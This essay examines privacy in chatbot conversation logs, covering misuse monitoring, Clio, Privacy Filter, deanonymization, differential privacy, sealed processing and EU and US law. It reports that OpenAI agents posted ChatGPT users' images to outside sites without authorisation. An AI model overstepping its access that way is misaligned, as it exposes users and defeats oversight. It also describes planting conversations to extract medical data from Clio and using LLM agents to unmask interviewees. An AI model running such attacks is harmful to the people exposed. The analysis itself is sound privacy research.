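Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they couldn't identify anyone. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

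Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that a different kind of attacker could do better. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat, and planted further conversations to make the system reveal someone's illness. Their attacker knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom, which a colleague could easily know about the woman with the numb hand. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and its answers were almost always right.

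Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. An outsider wouldn't know what a study was asking or when it was collecting conversations, and most planted chats would never enter the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design, and that malicious users reportedly already send Claude huge numbers of messages.

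Anthropic is probably right about the present risk to any one user. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, a particular chat has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, whatever an attacker plants. But the Imperial team's audit doesn't answer the criticism, because the team examined finished results and could not plant anything. Annamalai and colleagues favour formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues thought difficult to apply to written descriptions.

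### Looking for misuse without keeping the text

Some business customers have a stronger protection called zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. This makes it hard to detect misuse that becomes visible only over several interactions. Anthropic responded to this problem by requiring businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later said it would soften the rule.

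OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the text stays on computers the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together and alert OpenAI to the category and severity of a possible problem. OpenAI's staff can't read the text even after an alert, but the customer can investigate and choose to share it, for instance to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because the law requires it to report such material.

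When OpenAI announced the system, outsiders could not check that it worked as described, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September.

The design would be hard to extend to ordinary ChatGPT users. A business that receives an alert can investigate its own employees or customers. But if a person planning a shooting held the only key to the conversation, OpenAI would have to decide whether to call the police based on only a category and a severity score, without the context its reviewers use to dismiss false alarms.

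### Whether machine reading is disclosure

In all these systems, a machine reads conversations that the user did not send to it. Whether this violates contextual integrity depends partly on whether the machine counts as a new recipient.

One view is that automated monitoring doesn't disclose a conversation to anyone. A classifier can't gossip or think less of the user, who was already talking to a machine. If it scores a message as harmless and nobody sees the score, no one has learned anything. Many people seem to share this view to some extent, since few of the Twitter users in Fiesler and Proferes's survey were uncomfortable with analysis by a computer alone.

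The other answer is that a machine can be a recipient because people act on what it finds. A classifier can cause someone to lose an account or receive a visit from the police without anyone choosing to read the conversation beforehand. It also creates information the user never provided, such as a dangerousness score. Users who know that a machine may pass on what they write may hold back, as they would if a person were listening.

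The second answer is more convincing, but it doesn't make every automated reading equally serious. How serious a reading is depends on what information the system can output, who receives it, and whether they can connect it to a person. The table compares the systems on these three points.

| System | What comes out | Can staff link it to an account? | Who may read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misuse detection | Flagged conversations | Yes | OpenAI's trained reviewers |
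| Clio for usage research | Descriptions of groups, and counts | No | Nobody |
| Clio for safety | Patterns, including small groups | Yes | A few authorised Anthropic employees |
| Private Safety Processing | The category and severity of an alert | Yes, to the business customer | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer agrees |

When Clio works as intended in usage research, it reveals little about any individual to anyone. The work of Annamalai and colleagues shows that this depends on how well the system protects private information. Misuse detection, by contrast, is meant to disclose information about individuals.

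### Judging misuse detection

A user tells an assistant something to get help, and a provider looking for misuse may pass it to a reviewer and then to the police. The information then has a new recipient and a new transmission principle, because it is passed on out of suspicion about the user. Whether this breaches a norm depends on what the chatbot is compared to. A telephone company isn't supposed to listen to calls, but doctors and therapists in many places may break a confidence to protect someone from serious harm. Neither comparison is settled for chatbots, so the answer depends on the second stage of the analysis.

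The interests of possible victims are strong enough to justify scanning conversations for serious violence, having trained people read what the scan finds, and calling the police about a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI's policy on law enforcement requests (2025) allows emergency disclosure only if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it. The same limit is sensible when the company contacts the police itself, because it restricts what the company hands over as well as when.

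The looser criteria that OpenAI adopted are harder to assess. They would have flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, but we can't tell from one terrible case how many harmless people they also flag. People bring violent thoughts to an assistant for many reasons, such as writing a thriller or calming down after a fight. If they fear a police visit, some will stop talking to the assistant, and it won't be able to direct them to help. OpenAI should publish how many users it reports and how often the police find a real danger. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

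These arguments apply to grave harm, not to every breach of a provider's rules. A company can block spam or a forbidden erotic story automatically, and it seldom needs to have a person read the conversation or to keep a record for years.

### Judging usage statistics

Usage research passes the second stage much more easily because the public learns how people use a powerful technology, and nobody needs to learn anything about a particular user. If the woman with the numb hand were in one of Clio's samples, Clio might count her conversation in a group about understanding neurological symptoms, and its first step should remove the mention of her mother's multiple sclerosis.

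Asking everyone for consent would be excessive for usage counts like these, and would skew them towards people who don't mind sharing. Users should still get plain notice and a way to opt out, since a study of 250,000 conversations can be done without the people who object. Anthropic has shown that such a restriction is workable. For METR's study of Anthropic's coding tool, the company used only conversations from consumers who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models.

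Usage research can lead back to misuse detection. When a study finds a group of conversations that break the rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safety team. The data doesn't identify anyone, but the team can use it to decide where to look, then run Clio again with the privacy protections off. This is defensible if the team is looking for serious harm, because it could have searched those conversations anyway. Anthropic should still explain this practice wherever it promises users that Clio studies only broad patterns.

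## The leak of ChatGPT users' images, and ways to collect and keep less

A provider has to keep copies of conversations while it trains on them, tests new models with them or searches them for misuse. The case for OpenAI's replay tests depended partly on those copies staying inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its users' data had leaked.

### How the images got out

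On 25 September, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that some of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software and websites) had sent data from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside sites. OpenAI identified 53 cases in which agents had taken images that people put into ChatGPT and posted them at unlisted links on image-hosting sites.

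OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, according to the version of the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, reports a total of 53 images. But The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says 53 may be the number of users, each of whom might have uploaded several images.

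The images came from people who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times reports that these users "had agreed" to it, which presents a default setting as consent. Opting out did work in this case, since OpenAI found images only from accounts that had left the setting on.

According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI removes account details before training and then runs a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI said it could not link the images back to accounts. That protects users from a curious employee, but it presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling the affected users what happened.

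"This is not an appropriate use of this data," OpenAI wrote on its incident page. It was also clearly inappropriate in Nissenbaum's sense of the word. Users sent the images to an assistant to get help. OpenAI copied them into its training systems on the grounds that the users had not objected, and nobody had authorised the agents to pass them on to a hosting site.

The leak is also an unusually clear counterexample to the argument that public availability makes reuse acceptable. Anyone with a link to one of the images could open it, just as anyone can open a shared ChatGPT conversation. But the users had done nothing to make the images reachable, so a stranger who found one could hardly claim that its owner had given up control over it.

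53 cases is a tiny number compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time of the announcement, and the leak happened before OpenAI tightened its safeguards over the summer. But OpenAI expected its review to take months, so the count could rise.

How the images leaked matters more than how many did. They were leaked by systems that were supposed to handle the copies, not by outsiders breaking in. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses such data in training. People handle copies of user data too. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported the same month that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the answers. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive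 details can get through.

A company should restrict and supervise every person and system that handles its stored conversations, but it can't leak conversations it doesn't have. The table lists five ways a provider could hold less, or reveal less from what it holds, and what each would still allow.

| Method | Training | Monitoring for misuse | Testing new models | Would it have stopped the image leak? |
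|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Yes | Only if the provider can restore the link to the account | Yes | No, OpenAI had applied it |
| Differential privacy | Yes, usually with a less accurate model | No | Yes, for fairly common failures | No, the original images would still be in storage |
| Short retention | Yes, on recent conversations | Partly | Yes | Perhaps for older images |
| Redaction on the user's device | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not with a filter that reads only text |
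| Sealed processing | No | Automated checks only | Only inside the seal | Yes, if the seal held |

### What Privacy Filter removes

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 for anyone to download. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates such as birthdays, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In the example OpenAI published with it, Maya Chen emails Jordan about a product launch. The filter removes both names, Maya's contact details, a file number and the launch date, and leaves the rest of the message readable.

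The filter labels each token (a word or fragment of a word) rather than writing a new version of the text, as a chatbot would. There are 33 labels. Each of the eight categories has four, which mark the beginning, middle or end of a detail, or a detail that is only one token long. The remaining label marks everything that can stay. The software then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, which makes it less likely to mask half a phone number and leave the rest.

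Two figures describe how well such a filter works. Precision is the share of the masked text that really was personal, and recall is the share of the personal text that the filter masked. For privacy, recall matters more, because whatever the filter misses stays in the data. The model card from OpenAI (2026) includes these results:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A large set of invented texts, with labelling errors corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% |
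| Invented medical and legal questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| The same questions, after further training on a tenth of the examples | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Short English sentences that announce the detail ("my home landline number: ...") | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| The detail alone, with no surrounding words | 81.6% | 58.4% |

The best result is impressive for a model small enough to run on a laptop. It still leaves a good deal behind at the scale of a chatbot. If a conversation contains ten personal details and the filter catches each with a probability of 98%, the chance that at least one survives is

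1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The filter scored very badly on the medical and legal questions, partly because of how the test was labelled. The labels covered only the details of the person asking the question, so masking the name of anyone else in the story counted as a mistake, even though it protects the relatives and clients whom users write about. Recall, which ignores this extra masking, is the fairer measure here. By that measure, the filter missed about a fifth of the text it should have masked, partly because the questions contained unusual account numbers.

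The filter is weak at catching addresses. In the short English sentences, it caught only 41.4% of them even when the sentence announced one, and 21.4% when the address stood alone. These tests are deliberately hard, but OpenAI reports an overall recall of 95.6% for what appears to be the same set of announced details and doesn't explain the difference. The filter also does worse in some languages, with a recall of 80.1% in Hausa against 93.1% in Portuguese.

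OpenAI uses a version with further training, so its results may well be better than these. But the September leak was of images, and the released model reads only text, so it could not detect a face or a name on a photographed hospital letter.

More importantly, OpenAI trained the filter to mask identifiers but deliberately keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person. Even a perfect version would change almost nothing in the conversation about the numb hand, because the woman never typed her name. Her tiredness, her worry and her mother's multiple sclerosis would all remain in the text. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and warns developers not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

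### Matching anonymous interviews to people

That remaining text is safe only if its writers are hard to identify, and language models have made identifying them much easier. The best-documented case is a dataset of interview transcripts that Anthropic released on 4 December 2025, with some details redacted. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI at work.

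In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave the scientists' transcripts to a commercially available language model that could search the web. Twenty-four of the 125 transcripts mentioned at least one publication. The model proposed works that fitted each description and rated its confidence. Li checked the seven strongest matches by hand and confirmed six. Some were theses, which have a single author, so the match identified the scientist. Other matches narrowed the possibilities to a paper's co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

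Other researchers have since examined the same dataset:

| Study | Interviews examined | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 that mentioned a publication | 6 (25%) |
| *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) | The scientists' interviews | 6 |
| *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) | 33 scientists who described past research | 9 (27%) |
| Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) |

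The percentages differ mainly because the studies use different denominators. Li's six matches are a quarter of the scientists who mentioned a publication but only 4.8% of all the scientists. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real names, so the researchers had to judge whether each match was right.

To get around this, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them. This figure is a poor guide to the risk for ordinary chatbot users, because the people came from a Reddit forum where they had introduced themselves publicly and linked to their own web pages. The results for defences are more useful. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still found the right person in 85.3%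 of them. Substituting false details worked better and halved average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The participants' consent does make this release much easier to defend than a scrape of private links. But the interviewer opened by asking each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result, and then asked follow-up questions. Anyone who answers helpfully discloses what identifies them, and a warning does little for people who don't realise that. In the interviews with the general workforce, the interviewer even promised that nothing would be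 "personally attributed" to the participant.

The scientists had something to lose, too. According to Li, some doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

### Why a story identifies someone without a name

Each fact in a story rules out most of the people it could be about. If *N* people might have written a text, and fractions *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of them fit three unrelated facts, the number who fit all three is about

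*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃.

Suppose a user in a city of a million adults mentions that she is a dentist, has twins and grew up in Portugal. If one adult in 2,000 is a dentist, 500 people remain. If one in 50 of those has twins, ten remain, and if one in 200 of those grew up in Portugal, the expected number of matches is 0.05. A second match is therefore unlikely, and anyone who finds a dentist in the city with twins and a Portuguese childhood has very probably found her. None of the three facts is an identifier, and Privacy Filter would keep them all. Similarly, Wen and Li cite an older estimate that a postcode, a gender and a date of birth are enough to single out about 87% of Americans.

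An attacker also needs somewhere to look up the facts. Scientists are easy targets because their publications describe the same projects in much the same words. A woman with a numb hand may have no public page that mentions it. But she is probably active on some forum or social network, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* found that language models could link pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person with up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with almost no recall for the best older method. An attacker who already knows her, such as a colleague or a former husband, does not need to search online.

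Before language models, identifying someone from de-identified text meant reading it, noticing the telling details and spending hours searching. That effort protected people much as the trip to the courthouse once protected court records, but language models have largely removed it. The protection will keep weakening for data that has already been released. Li points out that some of the scientists described unfinished work, which will become searchable when they publish it.

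So the value of de-identification depends on who gets the data afterwards. Removing names and account details helps a lot inside a company, where few people have both the text and a reason to find out who wrote it. But it is no longer enough on its own to justify posting a million conversations on the open web. The ShareChat audit, for instance, covered only leftover identifiers.

### Differential privacy and its price

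Differential privacy, which developers already use in some model training, limits a single record's influence without relying on guesses about which details are revealing. It guarantees only that any result is at most e^ε times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another.

Suppose, for example, that a provider wants to know what share of its users have asked about multiple sclerosis. Each user's app reports yes or no, sending the correct answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A user who has asked about the disease therefore sends "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't sends it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

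An observer who sees "yes" from one user therefore learns very little. If the observer had thought there was a 1% chance that she had asked, the chance rises only to about 3%. Yet the provider can still get its total. If 1,000 of 10,000 users have really asked, it should receive about

1,000 × 0.75 + 9,000 × 0.25 = 3,000

yeses, or 30%. Since the expected share of yeses is 0.25 plus half the true share, the provider can work backwards to 10%. The random lies would typically throw this estimate off by about 0.9 percentage points. With only 100 users they would throw it off by nearly nine, which makes the answer almost worthless. Differential privacy suits companies with a lot of users and questions about common things.

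The guarantee also weakens as the app answers more questions about the same person. After ten separate answers given in this way, the permitted ratio can grow to as much as 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which is hardly a limit. Someone who talks to an assistant every day produces far more than ten records, so a promise that covers "each conversation" is much weaker than one that covers everything a user has written. A claim of differential privacy means little until the provider says which of these it covers and what ε it chose.

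In 2025, researchers at Google applied the method to chat logs in a system called Urania. It has the same aim as Clio, but adds noise when grouping the conversations and choosing keywords for each group. A language model then writes each group's description from the keywords alone. This design provides the kind of formal guarantee that Annamalai and colleagues want for such systems. The results are less detailed, because a few keywords convey less than a summary and the noise tends to hide unusual topics.

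For training, a developer usually limits how far each example can move the model's weights and then adds noise. If *g*ᵢ is the change that example *i* calls for, *C* the largest size allowed and *B* the number of examples in a batch, the developer applies

(1/*B*) × (Σᵢ *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise).

No single conversation can then have much effect on the model, and the model is unlikely to repeat it. But the model also learns less from rare examples, including conversations about a rare illness or in a minority language, where more data would have been most useful.

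Differential privacy is less of a problem for testing, because OpenAI could publish a count of failures with random noise added. With ε = 1 and one conversation per person, the noise would typically change the count by one or two. GPT-5.4's "calculator hacking", with about 35 cases in 100,000 answers, would still be clearly detectable, but a failure that occurred once would not. Monitoring for misuse is impossible under differential privacy, because monitoring is meant to find a particular account and differential privacy is designed to prevent that.

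Differential privacy would not have helped the people whose images leaked, because it protects the output of an analysis, while the raw data usually stays in storage unchanged.

### Keeping conversations for less time

Deleting data early is technically simple. For someone who chats at a steady rate, a provider that stores conversations for five years eventually holds about 61 times as many as one that deletes them after 30 days. Anthropic uses both periods, depending on whether the user allows training on their chats, so a breach could expose far more of one user's conversations than another's.

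Providers seem able to do most of what they do with chat logs while keeping them for only a few weeks. OpenAI's forecasts work best with recent traffic, and a month of ChatGPT contains far more conversations than the 1.3 million OpenAI analysed. A developer could also train on a month of conversations, though it could not reuse them for its next model. When Anthropic insisted on keeping business customers' data to look for misuse of its strongest models, it asked for 30 days.

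Providers would miss patterns that take longer to emerge, such as a user gradually becoming delusional or a fraud that lasts six months. They can reduce this loss by keeping only what they have flagged. They can also recognise a returning banned user by storing account details, without keeping everything that person wrote. Users would lose their chat history too, unless the provider stored it in a form that only the user could unlock.

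A short retention period tends to apply to only one copy of a chat, which limits the protection it gives. OpenAI's deletion of chats, for example, doesn't cover copies that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and the leaked images were copies of this kind. A deadline that covers the user's visible history but not the training copy misleads users about what has been deleted. A provider that advertises a deadline should therefore apply it to every copy or state which copies it excludes.

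### Removing details before they are sent

The other methods begin after the provider has received the conversation, but a filter on the user's own device could remove details before the message is sent. Privacy Filter is small enough to run in a web browser. An app could replace "Ben Morgan" with a label, send the masked message to the assistant, and put the name back when the answer arrives. The provider would never receive the name, so neither a contractor nor an agent could leak it.

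This would be especially useful when people paste in documents written by or about others. An assistant can usually translate a letter just as well with labels in place of the names. The immigration firm's employee could have got the same help without giving the provider, or WildChat's readers, the clients' names. Unlike most protections that providers offer, this one also helps people who never used the chatbot.

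Filtering on the user's device fails when the sensitive fact is also the useful one. The assistant can't say whether a user's numb hand is worrying if the device has removed the mention of their mother's illness. A cautious filter would remove names and keep symptoms, but the story that remains could still identify the user.

Training and testing can continue almost unchanged with masked text. Misuse detection becomes harder because a reviewer judging whether a threat is credible would see that the user plans to hurt someone, but not who or where. The provider would still know which account wrote the message. People with bad intentions would also have a strong reason to switch the filter on. OpenAI could reasonably want the app to leave messages about violence unmasked, but the app would then have to inspect every message for danger on the user's device, which some people would find more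 intrusive than what it replaced.

Whether the filter is on by default matters as much as how well it works, because few users change privacy settings. A separate tool would mostly protect people who are already careful. A provider that took data minimisation seriously would redact names and account numbers in its own app by default.

### Processing that the provider cannot look into

Sealed processing goes further. The conversation travels to the provider's servers and a large model answers it there, but the provider arranges things so that its own staff can't read it and no copy remains. Apple introduced the best-known version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. In outline:

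1. Apple publishes the software that runs on these servers, so that outside researchers can inspect it.
2. Before sending anything, the user's device checks cryptographic evidence that a server is running a published version.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only such servers can open it.
4. The server produces the answer, returns it and discards the request.

The second step sets this apart from an ordinary privacy policy, which users have to trust the company to follow. The device won't send the request if the software differs from what Apple has published. Users still have to trust the hardware, and to trust that someone competent has examined the software, but outsiders can investigate both.

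Meta's Incognito Chat brings sealed processing to conversations with a consumer chatbot, and Christakis has proposed that providers offer a "Sealed Mode". Under contextual integrity, the attraction is that the only flow is from the user to the assistant, to get an answer. There is no later recipient or new purpose, so there is nothing to apply the two-stage test to. With such a mode, the woman with the numb hand could ask about her mother's illness without having to think about reviewers, training runs or leaks. She could still send her sister a copy, but the seal would not protect that copy.

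A provider that seals conversations can't train on them or have people read them, and it learns of a bad answer only if the user reports one. It can still have the model refuse dangerous requests, and it can run automated checks inside the seal. But if no information may leave the seal, nobody will hear about a user who is planning a shooting. If an alert may leave, as in the Private Safety Processing that OpenAI designed for businesses, users need to know what information can get out. A sensible compromise might be to let the system end a conversation or suspend an account automatically, and to send text to a human reviewer only for the gravest threats. This exception would be written into the software that outsiders can inspect. Providers would have to accept missing some cases that a longer record would have revealed.

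The September leak suggests another way data could leave a sealed server. A sealed model that only writes answers can send a conversation only back to the user, but many assistants now search the web and use other services on the user's behalf. A search for "numb hand mother multiple sclerosis" reveals a good deal to the search company. An agent that can post files to outside sites could carry data out of a sealed server, much as OpenAI's agents carried images out of its training systems. A provider would need to restrict the sealed model's use of those tools, which would make the assistant less useful.

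The loss of testing is the hardest to accept, because people in a crisis are the most likely both to choose a sealed mode and to be hurt by a bad answer. Volunteers' conversations can't fill this gap, for the reasons discussed with WildChat. But the provider could run the unreleased model and the model that grades it on the sealed servers before the conversations are deleted, and release only a count of failures, with enough noise added for differential privacy. OpenAI's forecasts already consist of such counts.

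Researchers would then have no examples to read, so they could not check whether the grading model is making mistakes. Anthropic had the same trouble checking Clio's labels. A provider could check its graders on conversations that people had knowingly donated, and use the sealed counts to learn how often the same failures happen in everyone else's conversations. The forecasts would be somewhat rougher than OpenAI's are now, but the provider would not need to store private conversations to make them.

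## Public data and chat logs in European and American law

European law protects personal data even after people make it public, while American state privacy laws generally don't protect information that counts as "publicly available". The European approach is much closer to contextual integrity, although a German court has interpreted it loosely and the EU's governments want to relax it.

### Public data under the GDPR

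The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and has no general exemption for public information. If the stranger who copies the symptoms page is building a dataset in Europe, the regulation applies to the copy.

Its rule of purpose limitation resembles the first stage of Nissenbaum's test. An organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. In judging compatibility, it must consider factors such as the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data and its relationship with the people concerned. The rule also takes account of purpose, which Anupam Datta wanted Nissenbaum's theory to cover. Research generally counts as compatible if the researchers adopt safeguards, so a university team could defend a dataset like ShareChat more easily than a company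 could.

The organisation also needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require anyone's permission. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how this works for AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to pass three tests:

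1. Its interest is lawful, precisely described and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. It needs the data for that interest, and no less intrusive method would do. This test includes data minimisation, so the developer must justify the amount of data as well as the kind.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

The third test depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect when they gave the data. Public availability is only one of the factors the EDPB lists. Others include the person's relationship with the developer, the privacy settings of the site the data came from, and whether people know that their data is online. The Grok users whom Forbes contacted did not know, which would count in their favour.

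The EDPB also writes that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean users can expect it. This weakens the main defence of training on chats by default. The opinion cites a 2023 judgment on Meta in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, doubted that "product improvement" could override users' rights when users could not reasonably expect processing on such a scale.

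The EDPB's opinion suggests precautions that could weigh in a developer's favour. The developer could wait between collecting data and training on it, let people object beforehand without giving a reason, and exclude websites that have opted out of scraping. But the opinion doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two regulators could use the same list and disagree. Diamantis makes a similar criticism of the values in the second stage of contextual integrity.

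### Sensitive data that someone has "manifestly made public"

The GDPR bans organisations from processing sensitive data, such as information about health, sexual orientation or political opinions, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which seems similar to the argument that public availability makes reuse acceptable.

The Court of Justice reads the GDPR's exception for data "manifestly made public" narrowly. The person must have intended to show the information to the general public and made that clear by a deliberate act. A woman who sends her sister a link to a chat does not meet this test. A ChatGPT user who ticked "Make this chat discoverable" comes closer, but so many people misunderstood the box that a court might not accept a tick as clear enough.

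The exception also covers only information that people make public about themselves. The woman can give up this protection for her own symptoms but not for her mother's multiple sclerosis. Information counts as health data if someone can infer a person's health from it, so the rule can still apply to a conversation that doesn't name an illness. Nissenbaum's "data food chain" led to a similar conclusion about inference.

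The privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court held that his statement did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from partner websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising. It also held that data minimisation prevents a social network from using everything it has collected about someone to target advertising, without limits on time or type of data.

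Schrems's organisation, noyb, read the ruling more broadly. According to noyb's *CJEU* (2024), the Court limited the use of public personal data to the purposes for which people had published it. That would be very close to contextual integrity, but the Court's formal answer is narrower. It says that disclosing one fact doesn't permit the use of other data on the same subject, and it doesn't settle every later use of the disclosed fact itself. By this reasoning, posting one conversation about depression on a forum doesn't permit the use of the others that the provider holds.

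### The Cologne ruling on Meta's AI training

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU, and on their interactions with its AI. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency ban on using the posts, which the court refused in May. The request covered only posts, so the court did not decide whether Meta could train on people's interactions with its AI.

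The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs. They examined the evidence only briefly, as courts do in emergency proceedings, and found no reliable alternative that would work as well. Public availability helped Meta in the balancing test because anyone could already read the posts and find them through a search engine, so the judges thought training was unlikely to cause new harm, such as trouble at work. They treated publicity as a reason to expect less harm, which is more reasonable than concluding that public posts carry no privacy claim.

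The court was stricter about expectations, holding that users could expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to begin. Meta pointed out that other AI companies scraped the web, but the judges replied that an industry's possibly abusive habits don't determine what people may legitimately expect. In principle, this answers Diamantis's fear that companies can wear down a norm by repeatedly breaking it, but the court still let Meta use older posts, largely because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

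The ruling is least convincing on people who appear in somebody else's posts. They can't change that person's settings, and the court accepted that the exception for manifestly public data doesn't cover them. But the court applied a rule from a search engine case and held that the ban on processing their sensitive data takes effect only when they ask for its removal. If a daughter posted about her mother's multiple sclerosis, the mother would have to find the post before she could ask. She could look up her name on a search engine, but she has no way to search Meta's training data.

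The judges acknowledged that they might have to refer this question to the Court of Justice in full proceedings. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch has analysed the ruling together with a Schleswig judgment on the same training. FAU's *Blogged* (2025) summarises the analysis and reports serious worries about the proceedings.

Contextual integrity would support part of the result. People who post publicly under their own names have set few limits on who can receive what they post, and Meta gave notice before it began. The theory would not justify the treatment of relatives and friends, who published nothing and had no usable way to object.

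### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

The EU may soon add a rule on AI training to the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. National governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. A new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Providers often rely on this basis already, so the article would settle a legal dispute in their favour.

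The disagreement is about how much of the balancing test would remain. noyb's *AI* calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over people who have never been their customers and even for chats written decades ago. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the legal basis would still be Article 6 of the GDPR, with a right to object. Article 6 contains the balancing test, so regulators could presumably go on applying it, but a company would surely argue that lawmakers had already done the balancing. If courts agreed, people's reasonable expectations, which are the part of European law that most resembles contextual integrity, would matter much less.

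The Council did reject one large change. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission had wanted to establish that data isn't necessarily personal even if it could be used to identify someone, but governments kept the existing definition. This matters for de-identified chat logs because language models can easily match a story to its author.

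None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found its camps still far apart in early October. Accounts differ on how Germany voted in the Council. noyb writes that the text passed with Germany's support, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. But the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and a missing impact assessment, so they are poor evidence that Germany opposes the rule on AI training.

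### "Publicly available" information in American state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, but about twenty states have their own. These laws typically exclude "publicly available" information from their definition of personal data. Californians therefore can't use their state's privacy law to see such information, have it deleted or stop its sale.

California's definition of publicly available information includes information from government records, information from widely distributed media, and information that a business reasonably believes the person made available to the general public. It also includes information that the person disclosed to someone else who then made it available, unless the person had restricted it "to a specific audience".

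The exemption's reference to an audience partly reflects contextual integrity, but how it applies to shared chats is unsettled. A company that scraped the symptoms page could argue that a link without a password does not restrict the audience. The user could reply that she chose an audience of one, and that OpenAI described such links as meant for sharing between individuals. A scraper that knew this would have trouble claiming it reasonably believed she was addressing the public. Her case would be stronger if only members of her workspace could open the link, and much weaker if she had posted it on a forum.

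Her mother is in a worse position, because she probably told her daughter about her own illness without asking her not to share it. If the link counts as public, a company could argue that the mother set no restriction, so her diagnosis also falls outside the law. Families rely on tacit norms so that they don't have to state restrictions, and a rule that covers only stated restrictions does not protect most of those norms.

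The table compares the likely results, assuming that each law applies to the organisation doing the copying. California's law often doesn't, because it covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size. It wouldn't restrict a university team or a lone programmer copying the page.

| Information | EU law today | California's privacy law | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's own illness, in a public post | Protected, though the ban on using sensitive data probably doesn't apply | Exempt | Depends on the new recipients and purpose |
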